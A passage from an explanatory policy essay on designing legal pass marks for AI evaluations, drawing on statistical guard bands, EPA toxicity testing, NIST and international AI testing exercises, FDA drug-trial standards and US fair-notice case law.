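The two rates set which machines the test should almost always accept and which it should almost always reject. For machines in between, the result depends partly on luck. An AI law could also set two rates. To pass 95% of models with a true accuracy of 92% and fail 95% of those with a true accuracy of 88%, a tester needs about 600 independent questions. If the rates are 91% and 89%, the tester needs about 2,400, because halving the gap quadruples the number of questions.

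### Water fleas as a measuring instrument

A laboratory can count a voting machine's errors by comparing its output with the correct answer. Tests on living animals are a closer parallel to AI evaluations because they have no correct answer to compare the results with.

The US Clean Water Act allows permits that forbid toxic discharges in general terms, because a mixture of pollutants can do harm even when no single one exceeds its limit. To test for toxicity, a laboratory keeps water fleas, minnow larvae or algae in clean water and in several dilutions of waste water, and compares how they grow and reproduce. After a first lawsuit and a settlement, EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2002) ratified revised test methods. Electric utilities, industrial firms and cities challenged four of these methods and lost in *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental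 Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2004).

EPA conceded that nobody could show whether the tests were right on average. A chemist can dissolve a known amount of mercury in pure water and check whether an instrument detects it, but toxicity here is defined by how the fleas respond, so there is no independent true value. The court accepted that EPA could establish scientific validity by other means, chiefly by measuring how closely repeated results agreed. An AI regulator would need the same allowance, since nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of reasoning ability.

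The two sides analysed largely the same data, but EPA calculated a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of about 0.43, while the challengers got 1.47. EPA's figure was within the range of chemical methods it had already approved. The challengers had converted the results from percentages into "toxicity units" (100 divided by the percentage) before doing the statistics.

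In an invented example, four laboratories report 100% and a fifth reports 10%, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.44. In toxicity units, the same results are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the coefficient is 1.29. The court held that the conversion distorted the data. A similar dispute could arise over AI scores, because an error of one percentage point is about 1% of a 90% pass rate but 10% of the corresponding failure rate.

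The parties also disagreed about false positives, the agency's term for false failures. EPA found a rate of 1.3% overall and no more than 5% for any test, while the challengers alleged rates between 12.5% and 56%. EPA counted only clean samples that the test reported as toxic. The challengers counted every result above the median for the same sample, and by that measure even a very precise test would have a great many false positives.

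But they had identified a real difficulty. Suppose a permit allows three toxicity units, and a discharge usually measures two but occasionally four. A regulator can't estimate from clean samples how often that permit holder will fail. Randolph wrote that this was "certainly a problem for which EPA's system must account", though the court treated it as a matter of precision and pointed out that variation also lets some violators escape detection. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of a low error rate measured only on obviously safe models, because it needs to know the rate for models close to the pass mark.

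EPA designed the toxicity tests to limit false positives to 5% but allowed up to 20% of toxic samples to pass, which favored permit holders. The agency later set out to choose both rates more explicitly. A peer-review record published by the California Water Boards describes an early version of a new toxicity statistic that kept one setting at 5% for every method and varied the other according to the false-positive and false-negative rates EPA wanted.

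EPA based much of its case on an interlaboratory study, in which it sent laboratories samples without revealing which were clean and which contained a known toxicant. More than 90% of the laboratories completed the tests according to the mandatory procedures. EPA withdrew some methods because it could not find enough laboratories to try them. The challengers objected that the laboratories knew they were in a study, but the court replied that EPA had promised only to conceal what was in the samples.

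The judges were applying arbitrary-and-capricious review, whereas *Chrysler* depended on a statute that required objective standards. This helps explain why they accepted variation that the agency had measured and explained, and did not insist on identical results. They also treated the validity of the method as separate from the accuracy of any single result. EPA had warned against seeking a civil penalty based on one test, and the court left permit holders free to argue in a later case that a particular result was wrong.

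### Which questions the score stands for

The calculations for 1,000 questions assumed that each test uses new questions. If the questions stay the same, repeated scores usually vary less. For example, a model might always get 850 of the questions right, always get 50 wrong and answer the other 100 correctly half the time. Its average score is 900, but the standard deviation falls from 9.5 to 5 because only the results on those 100 questions vary between runs.

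NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already proposed treating the questions as a sample from such an unseen population.

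NIST used the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks to compare ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. On a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model did better on the questions in the set, but there was no good evidence that it would do better on other questions of that kind.

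A law has to specify which of the two kinds of accuracy its pass mark refers to. Legislators presumably care about generalized accuracy, because users will ask questions that aren't in the test. Generalized accuracy requires a wider margin, even if the tester runs the same questions many times. In the example above, running every question ten times would reduce the standard deviation for generalized accuracy only from 0.95 percentage points to 0.82, since most of the uncertainty comes from which questions the tester drew.

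NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates differences between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. It gives more precise results but requires more assumptions. A developer whose system fails could challenge those assumptions, so a regulator that wants to use the method should write it into the test procedure beforehand.

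Similar questions add further uncertainty, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the rest. The International Network's third joint exercise included about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. But the source datasets listed in its technical report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supplied only 158 tasks in English, which the participants translated into eight other languages. If a task is ambiguous in English, its Hindi and Korean versions are probably ambiguous too.

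Suppose a test of 1,000 questions consists of 100 originals in ten versions each, and results on any two versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, times what it would be if the results were independent. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass about 16% of the time instead of 2.9%, and the tester would have to require about 930 right answers to keep the risk of a false pass at 5%.

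### How the settings change the score

Laboratories that use the same questions can still differ in how they run the model. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 leading models, the newest from late 2025, through more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving a model each task five times. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. The agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when somebody reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

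In the other half of the International Network's exercise, testers deliberately varied the settings. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, groups from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. They all started with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and then each group changed different settings.

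Raising the temperature reduced one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no more successes. Changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect on overall success, which seems to conflict with the Princeton finding. But the exercise covered only two models and a few variations, and UK AISI lists limited statistical power among the exercise's weaknesses, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

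The result for computing budget is also unlikely to hold for stronger models. In July 2026, the UK institute and its US counterpart at NIST tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, for which they allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models had completed it in six and seven.

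One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the law restricts any model that completes the attack at least once in ten attempts. A laboratory would see no successes about 35% of the time, and two laboratories that each made ten attempts would reach opposite legal conclusions about 45% of the time. For rare abilities, the number of attempts can matter more than any other test setting.

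### Graders that err in one direction

Adding more questions reduces random error but not a grader's bias. In the part of the joint exercise on fraud and leaks, two language models graded transcripts that people also marked. The models disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, respectively, and were more lenient in most languages. Seah and colleagues explain that the people could consult the models' marks while they worked. Fully independent markers might therefore have disagreed with the models more often.

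A much better grader could still turn a failure into a pass. Suppose it wrongly fails 1% of safe answers and wrongly passes 25% of harmful ones. A model that gives safe answers 88% of the time will score 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.25, or 90.1%, on average. The grader misgrades fewer than 4% of answers, but that is enough to lift the model's average score above a pass mark of 90%. A longer test would only make a pass more likely.

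Regulators can estimate such a bias by having experts mark a random sample of the same answers, then adjust the full score by the average difference. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends considering in its guide. In the example, experts who marked 200 answers would on average pass about two percentage points fewer than the grader, so the adjustment would bring the score back to 88%. The correction has its own standard deviation, about 1.4 points, which should be included in the guard band. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents free software for such calculations, cites evidence that the method works poorly when experts have marked very few examples.

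Faulty tasks are another source of bias. In the hacking exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable by other routes, so the bugs were not to blame for all of these failures. But if a model failed half the tasks, bugs affected 6.5% to 20% of all tasks, far more than any guard band calculated from chance alone.

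The law needs a rule for responses that are impossible to judge because of a technical failure, much as voting-machine tests have a rule that excludes the voter's mistakes. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks, so these responses lower it. If 45 of 100 responses pass and ten are impossible to judge, the pass rate is 45% by their definition and 50% if the tester leaves those ten out.

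### When several bodies test one model

These joint exercises resemble an interlaboratory study but measure something else. In the hacking exercise, the groups used the shared baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent, then divided the variations among themselves. UK AISI's summary gives no figure for how closely the baseline scores agreed. The Kimi K3 assessment presents the two institutes' results together rather than institute by institute.

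An earlier exercise, on safety in ten languages, had even less replication. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), aimed to develop a common approach for many countries and to compare model graders with human ones. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Singapore ran both models for all ten languages on its own platform. Kenya marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers but did not repeat the evaluation.

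Nobody can set a guard band properly without a figure for how much laboratories disagree. Suppose that results from well-run laboratories differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Combining this with the 0.95 points from chance in a 1,000-question test gives a total standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the tester would need to demand about 929 right answers instead of 916. Using 10,000 questions would lower the requirement only from 92.9% to 92.5%. A regulator would do better to send several laboratories the same model under a code name, as EPA did with its water samples, and find out which instructions they interpret differently.

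NIST's guidance doesn't yet provide such a figure either. The January 2026 draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's statistics cover two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's outputs and the choice of questions, but prompt format and the test environment may add others.

NIST's more recent drafts concern other problems. One from August 2026 gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may suit a company choosing a product, but everyone has to take the same test for a pass mark to work. Another draft, open for comment until February 2027, is about evaluating uplift, which is how much AI helps people do things they otherwise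 couldn't.

### What a fair rerun needs

One laboratory can check another's score only if it knows exactly what the other did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep complete logs of the model's work and the grader's marking, along with the versions and settings used. A law that relies on such a test would have to make much of this compulsory.

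| What can differ | What the procedure should fix | What the laboratory should record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the company running it | Version, provider, date and known serving details |
| Safeguards | Whether they are on or off | The setting and any attempt to bypass them |
| Questions | The set, or the rule for drawing from it | Version of the set and every question drawn |
| Prompts and tools | Wording, available tools and internet access | Every input, output and tool call |
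| Effort | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and number of attempts | Actual settings and any attempt that hit a limit |
| Grader | Version, instructions and marking scheme | Every mark, the grader's output and the experts' marks |
| Scoring | How to combine attempts and treat faulty tasks | Code version, exclusions and the reason for each |

The model is the hardest item to keep constant when its developer or another company hosts it. The provider may change the configuration, or store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save money, without changing the product's name. The guide recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. A regulator could also ask the model the same few hundred reference questions before and after each test, or require the developer to preserve the tested version until the deadline for challenges has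 passed.

The guide also recommends labelling each run by its purpose, such as debugging or the final test. In a legal test, this would let an outsider see whether the laboratory ran the final test five times and reported the score it preferred. The laboratory should therefore log abandoned runs too, and state in advance which run will count.

Even a perfect rerun will seldom give the same score. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. If the true rate is 90% and each test uses 1,000 fresh questions, the two results will be within about 26 right answers of each other 95% of the time. If one laboratory reports 893 and another 912, the difference is no evidence that either made a mistake, and the fairest course is to pool the results. The model then has 1,805 right answers out of 2,000. That passes a 90% mark with no guard band but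 would fail with a 5% guard band, which requires about 1,822.

If the gap is larger, the regulator should check the logs before combining the scores. If one laboratory unknowingly tested a degraded copy of the model, the regulator should discard that result and repeat the test.

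## Drug trials: a numerical result inside an expert judgement

A guard band moves the pass mark, but passing still depends on a single score. American drug law relies less on the number. The maker of a new medicine has to produce a statistical result, and officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judge whether that result, along with everything else they know about the medicine, shows that the drug works.

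### What a trial measures

Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome researchers compare, such as recovery within a week or survival for a year. Most also have a control group of similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. Without one, researchers could easily credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Suppose 118 of 200 patients recover on a drug and 98 of 200 recover on a placebo. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large in the drug's favour if the drug had no effect. Here it is about 2.2%. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes 2.5% as the common threshold. (Researchers often write the same threshold as 5%, counting gaps in either direction.) With one fewer recovery on the drug, the p-value would be about 2.8%, above the threshold.

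The chance that a drug is useless depends partly on how many useless drugs reach trials, so it differs from the p-value, though people often confuse the two. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and trials pass 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones, about 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones will pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the successes would be false.

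### A legal standard without a number

Until 1962, the maker of a new drug had to show only that the drug was safe. Congress then required "substantial evidence" that it was also effective. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must be enough for such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

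Neither the definition nor the regulation that elaborates on it, section 314.126 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains a p-value. The regulation, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, is about how to design a study. It gives the purpose of a trial as separating a drug's effect from other influences, such as natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. It also covers the choice of control, the selection of patients, their assignment to groups, steps against bias, and the analysis. On statistics, the 1970 version required only "any appropriate statistical methods".

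The 2.5% figure comes from guidance, which binds neither FDA nor drug makers. Under the 2026 draft, officials may expect a stricter threshold when there was little reason beforehand to think the drug would work. They may accept a looser one for a rare or fatal disease, if the maker justifies it and officials agree to it in advance.

Meeting the threshold is also not enough. The effect has to matter to patients, and a very large trial can detect one too small for them to notice. Regulators may disregard a trial if many patients drop out. They may also disregard it if side effects reveal who is taking the drug and the endpoint depends partly on effort, such as how far a patient walks in six minutes. A well-run trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on others that found one. Even if the drug works, its benefits must outweigh its risks.

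### The arithmetic of two trials

The statute speaks of "investigations", in the plural, and for decades FDA read this as a demand for at least two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, its chance of doing so in two independent trials is:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 0.0625%

A useless drug has one chance in 1,600 of passing both trials, instead of one in 40 of passing a single trial. Of the 1,000 drugs in the earlier example, a second trial would leave 81 of the working drugs and probably none of the useless ones. The drawbacks are having to run a second trial and losing nine more working drugs to bad luck.

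The 0.0625% figure accounts only for errors due to chance. If both trials use the same flawed questionnaire, both can be wrong for the same reason, so the 2026 draft suggests that two trials of different designs may be more persuasive than an exact repeat. The figure also applies only if the maker ran just two trials. A maker that ran five trials of a useless drug would have about a 0.6% chance of getting at least two successes, nearly ten times as high. FDA guards against this by weighing every relevant trial, including the failures.

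A single trial can offer the same protection against chance if its result is strong enough. In the example with 200 patients in each group, 130 rather than 118 would have to recover on the drug to bring the p-value down to about 0.06%.

### From two trials to one

The two-trial convention has been weakening since 1997, when Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence". Cancer specialists adopted this early. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes Hege, a drug developer who debated the question with a colleague in the 1990s and has not run two trials for an approval since.

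In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's "default position". BioPharma Dive reported that they wanted to end the "two-trial dogma", although many recent drugs had already reached the market on one main trial. Former senior officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that Makary and Prasad gave no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they predicted.

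The draft guidance followed in June. The previous draft, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2019), had put the two-trial route first. The new draft instead emphasizes what had been the exception, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

It describes two main ways to succeed with one trial. An ordinary trial can suffice if strong confirmatory evidence supports it, generally from well-controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Without such evidence, the trial itself has to be "highly persuasive". It should enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, use an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, and give consistent results across important groups of patients. Evidence from early-phase studies may then be enough to confirm its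 result.

Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Only a final version would replace the 1998 guidance. FDA may still recommend a second trial, for instance when the first left out age groups that will take the drug.

A single trial at 2.5% lets through 40 times as many useless drugs as two such trials, unless confirmatory evidence or a stricter threshold makes up the difference. That will depend on the officials who judge each application. The presumption has moved from two trials to one under a statute that has not changed since 1997.

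### Hynson and the right to be heard

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, so FDA had to review about 4,000 of them. FDA asked panels of outside experts to evaluate about 16,500 claims made for these drugs. The panels found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims, and found only 434 drugs effective for every use their makers claimed.

One of the doubtful drugs was Lutrexin, which its maker, Hynson, recommended for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. Hynson first sent the panel a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later gave FDA more data. The statute entitled makers to a hearing before FDA withdrew an approval. But in 1970 FDA issued its detailed rules on study design and limited hearings to makers that could offer at least some evidence meeting them. FDA refused Hynson a hearing and withdrew Lutrexin's approval.

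The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). A hearing would be pointless for a maker that plainly has no well-controlled study, because it can't win without one. The court thought the procedure fair because the regulations gave makers "full and precise notice" of the evidence they needed. It also doubted that the FDA could clear the market of ineffective drugs if it had to hold a hearing for each one.

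A footnote limits the ruling to precise requirements. An official can see at a glance whether a report includes a summary of its methods of analysis. But the rules also required "adequate assurance" that the patients were "suitable" for the study, and an official may not be able to judge that from the papers alone, so refusing a hearing on that ground might be improper.

Hynson itself won its hearing because a majority of the judges thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but doubted whether the FDA's strict threshold was compatible with the statute or due process, especially for a drug doctors had used for two decades.

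The federal appeals court in Washington later repeated the warning about imprecise rules in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* (text from OpenJurist). FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4* sets out the present procedure, which generally requires a drug maker seeking a hearing on effectiveness to rely on studies that meet "all of the precise requirements" of section 314.126. Several of those requirements still depend on imprecise words like "adequate".

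### Agreeing on the test in advance

A maker may spend years on a trial and then learn that FDA considers its endpoint irrelevant. Since 1997, makers have been able to reduce this risk by requesting a special protocol assessment. Under the process described in FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the maker submits its complete plan before the trial starts, and FDA aims to review it within 45 days. If they agree, FDA confirms in writing that it accepts the plan's critical elements, such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoint and the planned analysis. A maker may still run the trial without an agreement.

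The agreement covers the test but not its result, so FDA can still find that the effect was too small, that the drug is unsafe or that the application falls short in some other way.

Once the trial has begun, FDA may depart from the agreement only if the maker consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue" that has emerged since the trial began and is crucial to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. Examples include new data that undermine the endpoint, a safety problem with similar drugs, and a major change in how doctors diagnose the disease. FDA may also cancel the agreement if the maker gave it false information. A maker that changes the endpoint or the patient population on its own loses the agreement's protection.

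If FDA proposes to cancel an agreement, it must explain why in writing and offer the drug's maker a meeting. The maker can take the dispute to more senior officials. From 1997 to 2016, FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and cancelled fewer than 1% of them.

That rate is low, but FDA can cancel an agreement even after the trial has succeeded. Amarin had an agreement for a trial of its fish-oil drug Vascepa, with the level of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as the endpoint. The trial succeeded, but FDA cancelled the agreement in 2013 because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks in patients like those in the trial. Amarin had to wait for the results of a much larger trial, which showed in 2018 that patients on Vascepa had fewer heart attacks and strokes.

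FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each cancellation makes the whole process less valuable, particularly when a trial is complete or nearly so. The industry association BIO (2016) asked FDA to define "substantial scientific issue" more clearly. FDA's list of examples helps but is explicitly incomplete. A full list would have been hard to write because the clause exists to cover unexpected discoveries.

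### Makena and the surrogate that failed

Triglycerides are a surrogate endpoint, a measure that doctors use to predict how patients will feel, function or survive instead of measuring these outcomes directly. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. The FDA accepts a validated surrogate for ordinary approval. Since 1992, it has also offered accelerated approval for serious diseases, where the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The maker usually then has to confirm the benefit in a trial while the drug is on sale.

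In February 2011 FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The surrogate endpoint was birth before 37 weeks, which FDA thought reasonably likely to predict death and serious illness in newborns. In a trial of 463 women, 36.3% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% on placebo. A simple comparison of those rates gives a p-value of about 0.007%, far below even the 0.0625% threshold for two trials together.

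The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, reported its results in 2019. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drug also didn't reduce the surrogate, births before 37 weeks, which occurred in 23.1% of women on Makena and 21.9% on placebo. Because the drug didn't delay birth in this larger trial, the Makena case doesn't show that delaying birth fails to help babies.

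The maker argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. The placebo group's rate was indeed much lower in the second trial, at 21.9% compared with 54.9% in the first. But the first trial's rate was also unusually high for the women it enrolled, which could have made the drug look better than it was. A second trial in different patients can reveal that kind of problem, which doesn't show up in a p-value.

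FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. At the hearing two years later, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The commissioner and chief scientist withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial and twelve years after the approval. Congress had made withdrawal quicker in December 2022 and let FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

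### Wages and White Lion: evidence nobody had clearly demanded

*Hynson* relied on published regulations, but in a case the Supreme Court considered in 2025, FDA had issued mostly guidance. Under a 2009 law, the maker of a new tobacco product needs FDA's permission and has to show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For electronic cigarettes, this means weighing smokers who might switch against young people who might start.

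In 2021 FDA refused more than a million applications for flavoured products. Two companies that sold liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavours had submitted no randomised trial and no study following users over time. FDA found that they also lacked other "robust and reliable" evidence that their flavours offered benefits over tobacco-flavoured products. The companies replied that FDA's earlier guidance had not asked for such evidence. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court agreed and accused FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo" (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*).

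In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It considered whether the agency had changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons. The court found FDA's refusals consistent enough with its guidance. FDA had told makers that without well-controlled studies they would need other rigorous evidence. It had also recommended comparisons between products and warned that sweet flavours attracted young people. An internal memo had called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw", but FDA had replaced the memo and denied relying on it.

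FDA had told makers that their plans for keeping the products away from children would be "critical", but then skipped reading them "for the sake of efficiency". The court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether that mistake mattered. It declined to decide whether FDA should have set its evidence standards by formal regulation.

Under the court's test, an applicant has to show that the agency changed its position, which is harder when the earlier position was vague. An agency that says little in advance may therefore be safer in court than one that commits to a clear position.

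### What AI law could borrow

A legislature could require "substantial evidence" from well-controlled evaluations that an AI model is acceptably safe, and let expert officials judge whether the evidence is sufficient. This would suit the present state of AI evaluation better than a fixed pass mark in one respect. If a grader turns out to be lenient, officials can give the evaluation less weight and ask for another kind of evidence. Under a fixed pass mark of 90%, a model that scores 91% passes even if the grader was lenient.

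The developer and the regulator could also agree on the tasks, elicitation, grader and analysis before testing, so that neither could choose the method after seeing the scores. The regulator would need to be able to withdraw from the agreement if, for example, the questions leaked into the training data. It would probably withdraw more often than FDA does, because models and the methods of testing them change within months. A 45-day review is also long compared with the interval between model releases, though it is short compared with a drug trial.

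The burden of proof used in drug trials would need adjusting before it was applied to AI. A drug maker has to show a difference between two groups, so a small, careless trial usually hurts its case. An AI developer may want to show no difference. Suppose 50 people attempt a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and 50 without, and ten succeed with the model against five without. The p-value is about 8%, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the results are still compatible with the model raising the success rate by as much as 24 percentage points. If the law required only "no significant difference", developers would have an incentive to run the smallest study allowed.

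Drug regulators partly address this with non-inferiority trials, in which a maker tries to show that a new drug isn't worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. An AI law could likewise set the largest tolerable increase, say five percentage points, and require a study large enough to rule out anything bigger. The FDA warns that when a trial finds no difference between two drugs, it may be because neither worked. An AI study could similarly find no difference because the task was so hard that everyone failed with or without the model.

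Most AI benchmark scores are surrogates too, and few have anything like the validation FDA expects for ordinary approval. A regulator could treat them as it treats surrogates in accelerated approval, allowing release on condition that the developer runs a study to collect evidence from real use. After Makena, the regulator would be wise to require that the study start before release and to set a date when permission lapses without that evidence. Withdrawal works less well for AI, however, because nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, whereas FDA could stop sales of Makena.

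Developers would find expert judgement harder to predict than a fixed mark, which lets a company test its own model and estimate its chance of passing, as in the calculations for 1,000 questions. They would have to guess how officials will weigh a mixed record, and those officials may change their approach, as the FDA did in 2026 without any change in the statute. The public would also have to trust that the officials are competent and not under pressure from the industry or the government.

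The footnote in *Hynson* suggests a way to recover some of that predictability. The law could set exact requirements for what an official can check from the file, such as the number of questions, complete logs and a set of tasks the developer had never seen. The regulator could reject an application that lacked them without further argument. It would still have to judge whether the tasks were realistic and the elicitation strong enough, and on those questions it would have to give the developer written reasons and a chance to answer them.

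## Publishing the test or keeping it secret

An AI developer that has seen a test's questions can train its model on them, and the score is then poor evidence of how the model handles anything else. AI tests therefore work best when the questions are secret. But courts in the United States and the EU have refused to enforce tests against people who could not find out what the tests involved. Crash safety regulators hardly had to choose between publishing a test and keeping it secret, because a carmaker that knows every detail of a crash test still has to build a car that protects the dummy.

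### The seat-belt test with a missing instruction

The US doctrine of fair notice took its modern form in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric had distilled a solvent contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. EPA, which read its disposal rules as forbidding this, fined the company $25,000. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted EPA's reading as permissible but cancelled the fine because the company could not have worked out that reading beforehand. Even EPA's regional offices had been confused about it. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could identify, with "ascertainable certainty", what the agency expected.

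Three years later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied this to a test procedure in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998). Standard 210 covers the anchorages that hold seat belts to a car. A laboratory pulls on the belt using a metal block shaped roughly like a human pelvis, raises the force to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and holds it there for ten more. The standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

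Chrysler's 1995 Cirrus and Stratus passed the seat belt anchorage test when the company placed the test block against the seat back. NHTSA's contractor placed the block further forward, and a rear anchorage gave way after about 24 seconds, at a load of 2,829 pounds. The anchorages also failed when Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward, so nobody disputed the measurements. NHTSA sued for a recall of about 91,000 cars.

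The agency relied on a 1991 notice which said that if a standard leaves a test condition open, the car must presumably pass under every such condition. The agency also argued that makers could have found the right range of positions in Standard 208, which describes belts that fit anyone from an average six-year-old to a very large man. The court wrote that Chrysler might have satisfied NHTSA through "extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a psychic". It pointed out that the 1991 notice never mentioned the block and that Standard 210 did not refer to Standard 208. NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested cars that way. Even the contractor's test matched only one of the dimensions in Standard 208.

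NHTSA also argued that it did not have to give fair notice because a recall is not a punishment. The court replied that a recall costs a company money just as a fine does. But the court limited its ruling to recalls based only on failing a standard, and NHTSA had not alleged that the cars were unsafe.

The missing instruction in an AI test might be whether testers may rephrase a refused request or let the model search the internet. A rule could require a model to pass under any wording or number of attempts within published limits, rather than fixing each condition at a single value. The court objected to the vagueness of the 1991 notice, not to making a product pass across a range of conditions. Fair notice also doesn't seem to require publishing the questions, since NHTSA had to tell Chrysler where the block would go but not which Cirrus it would buy.

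### The data behind the pass mark

A company that knows how a test works may still want to know why the pass mark was set where it was. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged EPA's limit of 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material for new kilns. EPA had based the limit partly on a test at a Pennsylvania plant that measured about 0.20 pounds. The makers received the details only in April 1972, four months after EPA had adopted the limit. An engineer then calculated that the laboratory had sampled the dust wrongly and that the true figure was about 0.40 pounds, which would have exceeded the limit. EPA did not answer the criticism. The D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to EPA, holding that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

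The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) extended this to studies an agency had published in part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted rules for sending broadband internet over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. The FCC cited five field studies by its own engineers but blacked out passages it called staff opinion. The judges read those passages in private and found summaries of test data, recommendations and conclusions about the method. They ordered the FCC to release the studies in full and take comments, because an agency may not rely on a study while hiding the parts that might count against it.

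The amateurs were particularly interested in how the FCC estimated a signal's strength at a distance. Testers may measure the signal close to the line and calculate its strength farther away. The FCC assumed that below 30 MHz the signal falls by 40 decibels, a factor of 100, for every tenfold increase in distance. British studies suggested 20 decibels, a factor of ten. The limit at these frequencies is 30 microvolts per metre at a distance of 30 metres. If a tester reads 1,500 at three metres, the FCC's assumption gives 15 at 30 metres, which is half the limit, and the British figure gives 150, which is five times the limit. The court told the FCC to justify its figure or choose another.

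The hidden passages mattered. ARRL, the amateur radio association, reported that one of the unredacted studies found "virtually no decay" in emissions 230 metres from the device that fed the signal into the line.

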